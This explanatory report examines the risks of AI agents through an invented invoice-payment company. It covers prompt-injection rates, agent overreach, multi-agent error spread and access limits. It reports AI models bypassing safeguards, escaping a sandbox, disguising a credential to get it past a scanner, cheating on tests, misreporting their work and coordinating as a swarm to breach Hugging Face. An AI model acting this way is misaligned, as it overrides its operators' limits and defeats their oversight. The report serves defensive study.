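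Anthropic has used one of Gray Swan's automated attackers, which also adapts. According to VentureBeat, it succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts against Opus 4.8 in coding, or 2.09% with Anthropic's added safeguards. The older Opus 4.6 had resisted all 200 attempts in a separate coding test. The newer model wasn't necessarily weaker, because the attacks may have improved. Professional attackers also tested Opus 4.8 in 129 web environments. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios.

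Other tests allow a fixed number of attempts, and their results don't by themselves show whether an attacker could learn from one attempt before making the next. In the test where 2.0% of attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts, Schneier on Security gives 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan's later public tracker also allows 15 attacks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives success rates of 2.3% against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Gray Swan says it funds the public tests itself, though it also works with several of the companies whose models it ranks.

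OpenAI's own tests show that indirect attacks are much harder to stop than direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks but 3.77% of attacks in outside content. GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to find weaknesses, generated the direct attacks. For the newer GPT-6 Sol, Cross reports failure rates of 0.01% for direct attacks and 2.87% for indirect ones. A company that looked only at the direct-attack rate would badly underestimate the danger of attacks in its invoices.

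A low rate in one test may not hold in another. Attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon succeeded only 2.5% of the time in Gray Swan's tracker, but PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* claims successful attacks on it and on leading models from every provider, using long business tasks. PromptArmor sells AI security services, so it benefits from finding weaknesses. Success rates also vary by data source. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, a copy of a May 2026 leaderboard, lists overall rates from 10.7% to 29.6% for five models. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Group chat (n=15)* shows that every attack on those models succeeded when the commands came through a group chat. Fifteen trials per model are too few for a precise rate, but the invoice company should test each of its five sources separately.

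Models are getting better at resisting injection. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the model matches or beats Opus 5 on every reported injection test, although it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. But even at Opus 5's injection success rate of 0.2% per attempt, 100 hostile invoices a day would cost the invoice company $1,000, twice its daily limit. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have already saturated the commonly used tests, so a buyer can learn little from a near-perfect score on an old test.

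### Tools that cause harm without an attacker

Xu and colleagues treat failures in calling tools as a separate threat from injection. One cause is overlap between tools. Suppose the invoice company buys another firm and adds that firm's supplier database as a second lookup tool. Both tools return bank details, but one set is out of date, and the model has only the tools' descriptions to help it choose. Going from four tools to twelve raises the number of possible pairs from six to 66. Most pairs are too different to confuse, but someone has to find the ones that aren't. The extra descriptions also lengthen the model's input. Longer input lowered accuracy in Sinha's experiment on long tasks, though that experiment didn't involve tool descriptions.

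The model can also choose the right tool but give it the wrong arguments, which are the values it fills in, such as a supplier number or an amount. If a payment order has five arguments and the model gets each one right 99.9% of the time, about one order in 200 will contain an error. The harness can easily reject an amount that contains letters, but to catch a valid supplier number that belongs to the wrong supplier, or a $12,000 payment that should have been $1,200, it has to compare the order with the company's records.

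Sometimes the tool and its arguments are both acceptable but the action isn't part of the task. In OpenAI's example, an invoice agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and renews it so that invoice processing can continue. The company may allow payments of that size to that vendor, but it never authorised the agent to enter into a contract. A payment limit wouldn't prevent this, so the company also needs a rule that sends new commitments to a person.

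Outside connectors add a further problem because someone else can change them. A connector links the pipeline to another organisation's service, often through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for giving models access to tools. OpenAI warns that an update may give a read-only connector the ability to write. The invoice company's purchasing portal is one of its five sources. If the portal's operator added a function for placing orders, the portal would also become a fifth acting tool. The pipeline would then go from 20 paths to 25 without anyone at the company adding anything.

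OpenAI recommends blocking new actions until the person responsible for the connector has reviewed them. The harness can enforce this with a list of approved actions, though this will delay the company's use of new features. But the list won't catch an action that changes and keeps its old name. If the portal starts reporting prices in euros instead of dollars, the approved lookup will still run and the agent may pay the wrong amount. The company also needs to test its connectors regularly, using invoices for which it already knows the right answer.

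## What changes when the model chooses the path?

The harm a tool can do also depends on whether programmers decide in advance when to use it, as in a fixed workflow, or an agent decides during the run.

Suppose an invoice arrives from a supplier whose record carries a payment hold because a clerk has not yet confirmed its new bank details by phone. In the fixed workflow, step six compares the bank details, finds the hold and sends the invoice to a clerk, and the code gives the model no other option. The agent sees the same hold, but it has been told to pay what the company owes, and it can edit supplier records. It might stop and ask, or it might find an email that seems to confirm the new details, clear the hold itself and order the payment. If the details are genuine, the supplier gets its money sooner and nobody complains, but if a criminal sent them, the company has lost the money.

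### More paths than anyone can test

If the model has c choices at each of n steps, the number of possible paths through the job is

paths = cⁿ

A model that chooses among three options at each of ten steps can take 3¹⁰ = 59,049 paths, and over 20 steps it can take about 3.5 billion. A test set of 500 invoices covers less than 1% of the ten-step paths, even if every invoice takes a different one. Three options is a low estimate, because a search box accepts any text.

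A fixed workflow is easier to test than an agent because programmers can test each step separately. If each step depends only on the input the code gives it, ten steps with three possible results each make 30 cases. An agent's choice at step seven may depend on everything it has read and done since step one, so testing that step alone shows little about what the agent will do in a full run.

Most of the 59,049 paths are rare. Suppose the agent makes the usual choice 95% of the time at each step and otherwise picks one of the other two. About 60% of runs would then follow the usual path from start to finish. The 201 paths that depart from it at most twice would account for 98.8% of all runs, and a company could test all 201.

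The other 1.2% of runs are spread over 58,848 paths. At 10,000 invoices a day, that is about 115 runs a day, most on paths nobody has tested. A trial of 1,000 invoices would include only about a dozen such runs. These rare runs are also likely to involve the most unusual invoices, where the agent most needs to improvise.

### Overreach

Clearing the payment hold is an example of overreach, in which an agent pursuing its assigned goal takes an action that nobody authorised. Overreach differs from an error, such as reading $1,200 as $12,000, because the agent does exactly what it planned, and from an attack because the goal is still the company's own. In the OpenAI example described earlier, the agent that renewed a lapsing subscription to keep invoices moving also overreached.

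Measures against errors and attacks may do little about overreach. A more capable model makes fewer errors, but it also finds more ways around an obstacle. A filter for injected commands doesn't catch overreach, because the model overreaches without any command from an outsider.

OpenAI's report on tests of its flagship model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), attributes most overreach in coding to the model's eagerness to finish and its tendency to treat anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. In one simulated task, a user asked the model to release emergency changes from an unreviewed copy of the code. A safeguard permitted releases only from the main copy, so the model rewrote the release script to allow an exception. In another task, a user asked for a helper that would run every hour and fix failing code checks. The model gave the helper every available permission and turned off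 approval for its individual actions.

The boundaries are not always clear. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described an internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, that was attempting a public contest in training small language models. Its user told it to post results only to the company's chat system, but the model followed the contest's instructions to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Nobody had planted those instructions to deceive it, so this was partly a mistake about whose instructions counted. But to make the post, the model also got around the restrictions of its sandbox, a closed-off environment meant to block outside access.

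### Persistence

The long-running model spent about an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox. Earlier models had given up on posting when they met the same barrier. OpenAI concluded that persistence makes such a model useful but also gives it more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

In a second incident, the model found that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions to its problem, and it tried to recover them. A scanner blocked the attempt after detecting an access credential. The model then disguised the credential to get it past the scanner and described doing so in its comments to the user. OpenAI observed that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even when the outcome is not.

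OpenAI paused internal use of the model. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions over long runs and added monitoring of whole runs. When it replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low in severity.

Persistence and overreach appeared together again in September. On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, the model had improved on "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard. But Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that it tended to go beyond its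 authorised tasks without checking back. In some tests it also did not accurately disclose what it had done. OpenAI has not shown that the greater persistence caused the overreach. Still, if a new model leaves fewer invoices unpaid, an invoice company should check how it got the extra ones paid.

### How often agents overstep

Most of the published rates come from tests of hacking ability. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that every model it had tested tried to cheat on some of its hacking tests. AISI defines cheating as any out-of-scope or prohibited action that serves the task's goal, which is nearly the same as overreach. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The models often failed to admit it when questioned afterwards.

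AISI then built a simulation to test for supply-chain attacks, a serious kind of overreach in which an attacker corrupts software that other people download and use. It gave agents difficult hacking challenges and counted how often they attacked software outside the challenge. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. AISI ran the tests without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the programs that normally block this kind of activity. The figures exclude lesser overreach and unfinished attacks.

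Clearer instructions greatly reduced misbehavior in AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reports that the model misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in two of 500 (0.4%) when they explicitly ruled it out. AISI was still running follow-up experiments at that point, so the 12% and the later 29.2% may not measure quite the same thing. The invoice company could make its own instructions clearer with little effort, by listing the records its agent may change and stating that only a clerk can lift a hold. It would still need software limits in case the agent acts against those instructions.

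GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before it attacked. According to Help Net Security, an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An office harness could cause the same problem by sending a stock reply after the clerks have gone home. The harness should keep the action blocked until a person answers.

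AISI has also seen overreach outside a simulation. In a hacking test with live internet access, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI catalogued 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol with its classifiers disabled. According to OpenAI, nobody had explicitly told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet, and AISI considers this a possible contributing cause.

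### From hacking tests to offices

None of these rates apply directly to an invoice pipeline. AISI told its agents to break into systems, gave them challenges where earlier attempts had failed, and removed a safeguard that customers normally have. An invoice agent isn't asked to break into anything and shouldn't have the tools to do it. AISI's main caveat is that the agents may have behaved differently after noticing signs of a simulation. This could bias the results either way, because a model might be careless if it thinks the environment isn't real or careful if it suspects a test.

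OpenAI's own tests include some that are closer to office work.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed a supply-chain attack during a simulated hacking challenge | 6.3% | 29.2% | Help Net Security |
| Attacked an off-limits system planted near a hacking challenge | 55.4% | 0% | OpenAI |
| Tried to work around a warning or barrier in a workplace task | 64% | 19% | OpenAI |
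| Made an unauthorised transaction in a workplace task | 38.0% | 6.8% | OpenAI |
| The same, with a policy on when to ask for approval | 7.4% | 4.3% | OpenAI |
| Received a flag for serious misbehaviour in replayed coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% | OpenAI |

The first two rows both come from hard hacking challenges, but they rank the models in opposite order. OpenAI built the second test after its agents broke into the software company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI penalises cheating in training generally, but says it did not train on this test. Whatever the reason for the difference, a company can't choose the safer model from a single overreach score.

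The transaction tests are the most relevant to invoices. OpenAI made them deliberately hard, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking resources, so the rates should be higher than in ordinary work. Still, they show that a model can spend money without authority even when nobody is attacking it and it could finish the task safely. The written policy on when to ask cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate by four-fifths but helped GPT-6 Astra much less.

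For the last row, OpenAI replayed 54,218 past tasks from its own staff with simulated tool results. A second model flagged actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. OpenAI calls the prevalence very low, but at 10,000 invoices a day, a rate of 0.063% would mean about six serious cases a day, compared with two harmful actions of all kinds in the illustration. Coding agents usually have much wider access than an invoice agent, so the rate for invoices could be far lower, but the company would have to measure it.

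### Designs between a script and a free agent

A company can give a model some freedom without letting it choose every action, but each restriction leaves some work undone. Suppose the invented company's fixed workflow can't finish 1,500 of its 10,000 daily invoices, each of which then takes a clerk ten minutes. Of these, 700 only need more searching, for example because the order number is missing. Another 500 need an unusual combination of actions that is clear from the start, such as splitting one invoice between two purchase orders. The last 300 need an action whose result determines the next one, such as writing to the supplier and acting on the reply.

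| Design (illustration) | Difficult invoices finished | Left for clerks | Clerk hours per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order fixed in code, judgement inside steps | 0 | 1,500 | 250 |
| Plan approved before execution | 500 | 1,000 | 167 |
| Freedom only in read-only stages | 700 | 800 | 133 |
| Free reading, then an approved plan | 1,200 | 300 | 50 |
| Free agent | 1,500 | 0 | 0 |

These figures assume that every attempt succeeds and leave out the time needed to approve plans.

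When code fixes the order of the steps, the model can still do work that ordinary software does badly, such as reading a smudged invoice or judging whether "A4 white" matches "copier paper". It can't add a step the programmers left out, so every invoice that needs one goes to a clerk.

In the second design, the agent lists its intended actions, a person or program approves the list, and the harness blocks any other action. The agent can propose an unusual sequence but can't improvise after approval. If the approved plan is to enter the invoice and pay it, the harness would stop the agent from lifting a hold. The weakness is that the agent has to commit to a plan before it knows what it will find. A plan loose enough to cover every discovery ("resolve any problems, then pay") gives the approver nothing specific to judge. People who review hundreds of plans a day may also stop reading them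 closely.

In the third design, the agent can search freely, but it has no tool that changes anything. At the end, it passes a supplier number, an order number and an amount to a fixed workflow, which checks them and makes the payment. The agent can't correct a misspelled record or email a supplier to ask for a missing number. Read-only access also has risks. In one of OpenAI's replayed tasks, GPT-6 Astra was investigating duplicate notifications when it extracted a service's secret credential and used it to read messages. And if the agent settles on the wrong order, the fixed workflow may pay the wrong amount even though it runs its steps in the right sequence.

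Combining the second and third designs recovers most of the lost work, because the agent writes its plan after it has finished searching. That leaves the 300 invoices that only a free agent can finish. At $40 an hour, having clerks handle them would cost $2,000 a day. A company that only wanted to minimise its costs would accept up to that much in extra expected losses to avoid paying the clerks. But one that has promised to keep its total expected loss at $500 a day would have to keep them unless it could show that the free agent added almost no risk.

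### How much freedom to allow

The argument for confining agents to scripted work is that its dangers are easier to list and test. A script also limits overreach, because the agent can take only the actions available at each step. Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed already work this way.

The usual objection to fixed workflows is that they fail on cases nobody foresaw. Sometimes the workflow only stops, which makes more work for clerks and delays payments. But it can also continue when it should stop. If a supplier goes bankrupt and writes that an administrator now collects its debts, a workflow with no step for such letters will match the next invoice and pay the old account. An agent that reads the letter could notice the problem, but a criminal could forge the same letter to redirect the money. In the read-only design, the agent can alert a clerk, who then decides what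 to do.

OpenAI argues that developers should start with limited, monitored use and widen a model's autonomy as they gather evidence and correct problems, because no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. It reported no serious circumvention of safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access to its long-running model. That is encouraging, but the period was short, few people had access, and OpenAI was judging its own product. Learning from use also means discovering some problems only after they cause harm. OpenAI quickly closed the model's unauthorised GitHub post, but other contestants had already copied the method.

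*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell et al., Hugging Face, 2025) argues that the risks to people grow as users give up more control. It ranks systems by their level of autonomy. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model picks between branches, then chooses tools and their inputs, then decides whether to continue and what to do next. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code on its own. The paper opposes building systems at that level and favors ones in which people keep some control.

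An invoice agent with a fixed set of tools falls below the top rung, so the paper doesn't rule it out. The ladder also leaves out part of what determines risk, since a simple script that can pay any account could lose more money than an agent that chooses its own steps but can only read. But the line Mitchell and colleagues draw makes sense for payments, because an agent that can write and run code can make tools that aren't on the company's list. The 2026 incidents involving sandboxes and supply chains make that concern more concrete than it was when they wrote.

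The gradual approach is practical for the invoice company, which could let the agent act freely on one kind of invoice, compare the results with its bank records and then add another kind. But the evidence applies only to the model that was tested. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November in place of the shelved version. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims that the new model scores 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost, so many firms will want to switch. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model behaves much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but is more likely to omit known obstacles when it reports its work. An agent that had cleared a payment hold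 might therefore leave the hold out of its report. A company that switches should return the agent to read-only work until it has repeated its tests on the new model, and it should check the supplier records directly for cleared holds.

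## What happens when one agent becomes many?

So far, a single agent or workflow has handled each invoice from start to finish. To get more done, a company can run more copies of it, each on its own invoice, or put several agents on the same task. If the copies stay separate, ten times as many runs lead to about ten times the expected loss. Agents on the same task read one another's work, so the others can build on one agent's mistake.

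### Five arrangements

Suppose the invoice company needs to reconcile a supplier's account by comparing its invoices, deliveries and payments. One agent could go through all three in turn. Three independent agents could each examine the account, with a final step that joins their reports without comparing them. An orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to other agents and collects their results, could give each of three workers one set of records and check what they return. Three peer agents could exchange messages until they agree. A hybrid has an orchestrator but also lets the workers message each other.

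Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared these arrangements in 260 configurations, each combining an arrangement, a model and one of six sets of test tasks. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all of which now have successors, and kept the instructions, tools and computing budget the same.

The results depended mostly on the task. On financial analysis, an orchestrator with three workers raised the average success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. On planning tasks in Minecraft, independent agents lowered the success rate from 56.8% to 17.0%, a relative fall of 70.0%. Averaged over all the tests, teams did 0.3% worse than one agent.

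Unlike the Minecraft tasks, the financial questions split naturally into parts, so one worker could read the news while another read company filings. To make a stone wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the material into place and crafted the wall in three turns. The orchestrator gave the recipe to one worker, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting was necessary. The test closest to invoice work, a set of common business activities with 16 tools, showed little difference between one agent and several. A single agent succeeded 62.9% of the time, a team of peers 66.4% and an orchestrator's team 62.1%.

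### What does "17.2 times" measure?

Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for agents with an orchestrator. The 17.2 figure can't mean 17 times as many failed tasks, because a single agent already failed 53% of the time.

The 17.2 is a trace-level figure. It uses the tokens in each run's record to estimate how much extra work comes from coordination failures. Tokens are the small pieces of text that models process and vendors charge for. A task-level figure divides the team's failure rate by the single agent's. The last column below shows this ratio, calculated from the average success rates.

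| Arrangement | Average success | Turns per task | Trace-level amplification | Failures relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Peers | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Orchestrator and workers | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 | 1.03 |

A third measure is the number of factual errors. Independent agents made 4.6% more than a single agent did, while agents that check each other made 22.7% fewer on average. These figures are compatible with the 17.2 because an error can lead to a lot of extra text without changing whether the final answer is right.

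The trace-level figure is still hard to interpret. It is highest for independent agents, even though they never coordinate and the paper's error classification shows no coordination failures among them. After Kim and colleagues controlled for other features of each team, the figure did not significantly predict success (p = 0.658).

A risk estimate depends heavily on the choice of measure. After its growth, the company in the illustration has two harmful actions a day. Multiplying by 17.2 would give 34 a day, while the task-level ratio would give 2.4 and the factual-error figure 2.1. The estimate of 34 is clearly the wrong one to plan with, but none of the three ratios measures harmful actions, so the company would have to measure those itself.

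Kim and colleagues also fitted an equation to predict how well a team would do. It explained about 37% of the variation in success on configurations left out of the fitting (a cross-validated R² of 0.373, where 1 would be perfect). A simpler version that used only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360, so the detailed measurements of coordination added little. The full equation was better at ranking, and correctly predicted the best arrangement in 87% of held-out cases. But for each of three newer models, it predicted that the hybrid would do best, and another arrangement did better.

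### The orchestrator as filter and weak point

An orchestrator that checks its workers' results can stop an error before it reaches the bank. In the illustration, two harmful actions a day, each losing $1,250 on average, cost $2,500 a day if nobody catches them. An orchestrator that catches 80% of them reduces the loss to $500 a day.

However, every worker takes its instructions from the orchestrator. If the orchestrator passes on a wrong rule about bank details, the company could lose $500,000 in one day, as with the bad instruction change described earlier.

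Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *From Spark to Fire* by planting a false statement in a team and tracking which agents came to rely on it. They tested two frameworks (ready-made software for building teams) that place an orchestrator at the centre. When the falsehood started with a worker, the infection rate was 9.7% in one framework and 15.9% in the other. When it started with the orchestrator, the rate was 100% in both.

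### Votes among copies

A company might try to fix this weak point by having three copies of a model check each payment and following the majority. If each copy is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two err or all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

If the copies always err together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and the company has paid for two extra checks that catch nothing. Copies share the same training and usually read the same documents, so all three may well accept a convincing forged invoice.

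Real copies probably fall somewhere between fully independent and fully correlated. Suppose they reach the same verdict for the same reason in half of all cases and judge independently in the other half. The majority is then wrong 6.4% of the time. More copies would help only with the independent half, so even a hundred could not bring the error rate below 5%.

The correlation between two checkers' errors in this example is 0.5. For two checkers with the same error rate e, the formula is

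correlation = (share of cases both get wrong − e²) / (e − e²)

Kim and colleagues report a redundancy of 0.41 to 0.50 for their teams. This measures how similar the agents' outputs are, not how correlated their errors are, since two correct answers also resemble each other. The invoice company can measure the correlation between errors by giving two checkers the same 1,000 payments with known answers. Each would get about 100 wrong. If the second checker also fails on about 10 of the first one's 100 errors, their errors are independent. If it fails on about 55, the correlation is 0.5.

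Using different models might lower the correlation, but it can also lower quality. On a web research test, Kim and colleagues found that mixed teams with an orchestrator scored an average of 12.6 percentage points below teams that used only the stronger model, while mixed teams of peers scored 2.0 points above them. Most of the mixed teams combined a strong and a weak model from the same company, so the results don't show whether two equally strong models from different companies would make better checkers.

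### When a falsehood spreads

Xie and colleagues also modelled the conditions under which an error spreads through a whole team. In their model, β is the chance that an agent adopts a falsehood in one round of messages from a colleague who holds it. The chance that an agent drops the falsehood in a round, for example after checking a record, is δ. The third quantity, ρ, measures how densely the agents are connected (it is the spectral radius of the matrix that records who reads whom). While few agents hold the falsehood, their expected number is multiplied each round by about

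growth per round = 1 − δ + βρ

The falsehood therefore spreads if βρ is greater than δ. Suppose there are four agents, β is 10% and δ is 20%. If all four read each other's messages, ρ is 3 and the falsehood grows by 10% a round. If three of them exchange messages only with the fourth, ρ is about 1.7 and the falsehood shrinks by about 3% a round.

In the experiments, agents hardly ever dropped a falsehood. The fitted values ranged from 0 to 0.025 for δ and from 0.37 to 0.92 for β. In five of the six frameworks tested, every agent ended up relying on the planted statement, even in some teams that included a reviewer.

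These results probably overstate the danger from ordinary mistakes, because the researchers wrote the falsehood into the first agent's instructions. When they inserted it as a plain message, it seldom corrupted the final result, although it did so in 46.7% of runs in one combination of framework and task. When they worded it as company policy, it succeeded in 85% to 100% of runs in five of the six frameworks. An invoice agent that reports a supplier's claim as "verified by accounts" could therefore do more damage than one that quotes the supplier.

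The condition also misses some cases, such as strict one-way chains, where ρ is zero but an error can still pass from the first agent to the last. In the layered teams Xie and colleagues tested, an error reached 92% of agents. The researchers describe their indicator as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

Their defence is a filter that splits each message into single claims, compares them with claims it has already confirmed, and blocks contradicted ones, sending them back for rewriting. It kept 89% to 94% of final results free of the falsehood, compared with 32% when agents reviewed their own messages. With detection on but blocking off, only 3.1% of results stayed free of it. The filter's strictest setting used 57,610 tokens and 218 seconds per usable result, compared with 12,749 tokens and 92 seconds for self-review.

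### Injection between agents

An attacker can use the same channels. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) attacked a team of six agents that analysed financial documents. Commands hidden in tool results succeeded 43% of the time, commands in messages between agents 31%, and attempts to manipulate the orchestrator's coordination 28%. These rates are somewhat high for current systems, because the models were old (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3) and Paul and Nandy reported the highest of the three results for each attack.

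Messages between agents were a less effective route for attacks than outside documents, but they are easier to overlook. A filter that checks only suppliers' documents will miss a command that one agent repeats to another in its own words.

Signing each message and recording where its content came from cut the 31% to 2.8%. Signatures alone can't explain the drop, because an agent that has obeyed an injected command can still sign its messages, so the record of origins presumably accounts for much of it. Restricting each agent to the tools for its role left the 31% unchanged, but in the tests it stopped every attempt to use access outside the agent's role. With all four of the paper's defences in place, overall attack success fell from 31.2% to 4.2%, and a run with 15 messages took 0.2 seconds longer. Paul and Nandy used a fixed set of commands, so an attacker who adapts might do better.

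### An unplanned team: the Hugging Face intrusion

Separate copies can also become a team without anyone intending it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' conduct for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

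Each agent had its own task and was supposed to work alone, but all of them could reach the same internal store of software packages. Xakep's *OpenAI опубликовала официальный отчет об июльском взломе Hugging Face* (2026), an article in a Russian security magazine, reports that one agent left a note there in May asking for a file, and others replied. In early July, the agents' activity brought the store down. OpenAI rebuilt it and restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had found another way to leave messages in it. The Indian Express's *How did OpenAI’s agent swarm hack Hugging Face?* reports that OpenAI admitted its researchers had not grasped the wider implications of what they found.

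Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the activity against Hugging Face. When 1,200 agents can all read and write in one shared place, there are about 1.4 million possible sender-receiver pairs (1,200 × 1,199), and OpenAI had planned none of them.

A hierarchy also formed. One agent posted about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and agents that received its assignments often delegated parts of them. METR sampled 30 runs and found nine that had received work originating with this agent. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes agents that put the group ahead of their own tasks, including one that seems to have accepted failure on its task so that the group could learn from an experiment.

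The agents first aimed to cheat the automated scoring system. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had correctly solved before the incident. Xakep reports that 93% of the discussion on the board concerned those 198 tasks. According to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, one agent then found Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them with the group. If the runs had been truly separate, that agent could not have shared the credentials.

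METR's account has some gaps. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, although the agents had been leaving each other notes since May. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records. That model had taken part in the incident, and they were not confident they would have noticed if it had lied.

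OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the company's production safeguards would have identified the incident as unsafe. OpenAI now plans stricter isolation and closer monitoring of agents' reasoning.

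An invoice agent has much less ability and opportunity to break into anything, but its runs may also be able to write to the same place. If one run adds "new bank details confirmed" to a supplier's notes, every later run can mistake this for the company's own record. The company should treat any field that agents can both read and write as a message channel, and give each run a way to hand over an invoice it can't resolve. If 10,000 daily runs share such a field, an estimate that treats them as independent will understate the chance that many of them go wrong on the same day.

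### When is one agent safer?

A team takes more turns than one agent even if no error spreads. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, a team with an orchestrator took 3.8 times as many, and a hybrid took 6.2 times as many. They also present these ratios as token use, but they state that every arrangement had the same token budget, so the ratios are a more reliable guide to turns than to tokens. Turns also grew faster than team size. By their fitted formula, going from three agents to six nearly triples the number of turns.

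Suppose one agent uses 10 cents' worth of tokens per invoice and the cost is proportional to the number of turns. At 10,000 invoices a day, switching to an orchestrator with workers would raise the daily bill from $1,000 to about $3,850. That increase is more than the orchestrator saved in the earlier illustration, which was at most $2,000 a day in expected losses. A single check just before payment would probably be cheaper.

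Teams can finish sooner when their members work at the same time, but an orchestrator has to wait for its slowest worker in every round. Context can also get lost, because each worker sees only part of the job and has to fit what it learns into a message. The worker comparing bank details, for example, may never see the email in which the supplier warned of a fraud. The evidence is mixed. Kim and colleagues found that failures to use earlier information were less common with an orchestrator (8.3%) than with one agent (15.8% to 25.2%), but that coordination failures, such as misread messages, reached 12.4% in hybrid systems.

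As a rule of thumb, Kim and colleagues suggest that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. The exact threshold is less certain than they claim, because the term for it in their equation is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.105) when the analysis accounts for the data coming from only six sets of tasks. The business tasks are also an exception, since the peers made a small gain there even though one agent already succeeded 62.9% of the time. Still, an invoice pipeline that completes more than 80% of its runs has little to gain from a team.

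One agent or a fixed workflow is therefore the safer choice for an ordinary invoice, where each step depends on the one before. A team is more useful for reconciling a supplier's account, because three workers can read the invoices, deliveries and payments at the same time. The workers can follow the read-only design described earlier and pass their findings to a single agent. That agent proposes corrections, and a program checks them against the original records.

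## How far can access limits cap the damage?

Sooner or later, an agent in the invoice pipeline will attempt something harmful, whether through a mistake, overreach or a command hidden in a supplier's document. How much damage it can do depends on its access. If the agent's login can't edit bank details, an attempt to edit them fails and the company loses nothing. Limits like this, enforced by software outside the model, are called containment. They follow an old principle of computer security, least privilege, which gives each program only the access its task needs.

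### Why an outside limit still holds

A permission in the supplier database stops an agent from changing bank details, whatever is in the model's input or output. The database checks which login sent the request and rejects the edit. An instruction to the model, such as "never change bank details", is less reliable because it is just more text in the input, and a convincing invoice may override it.

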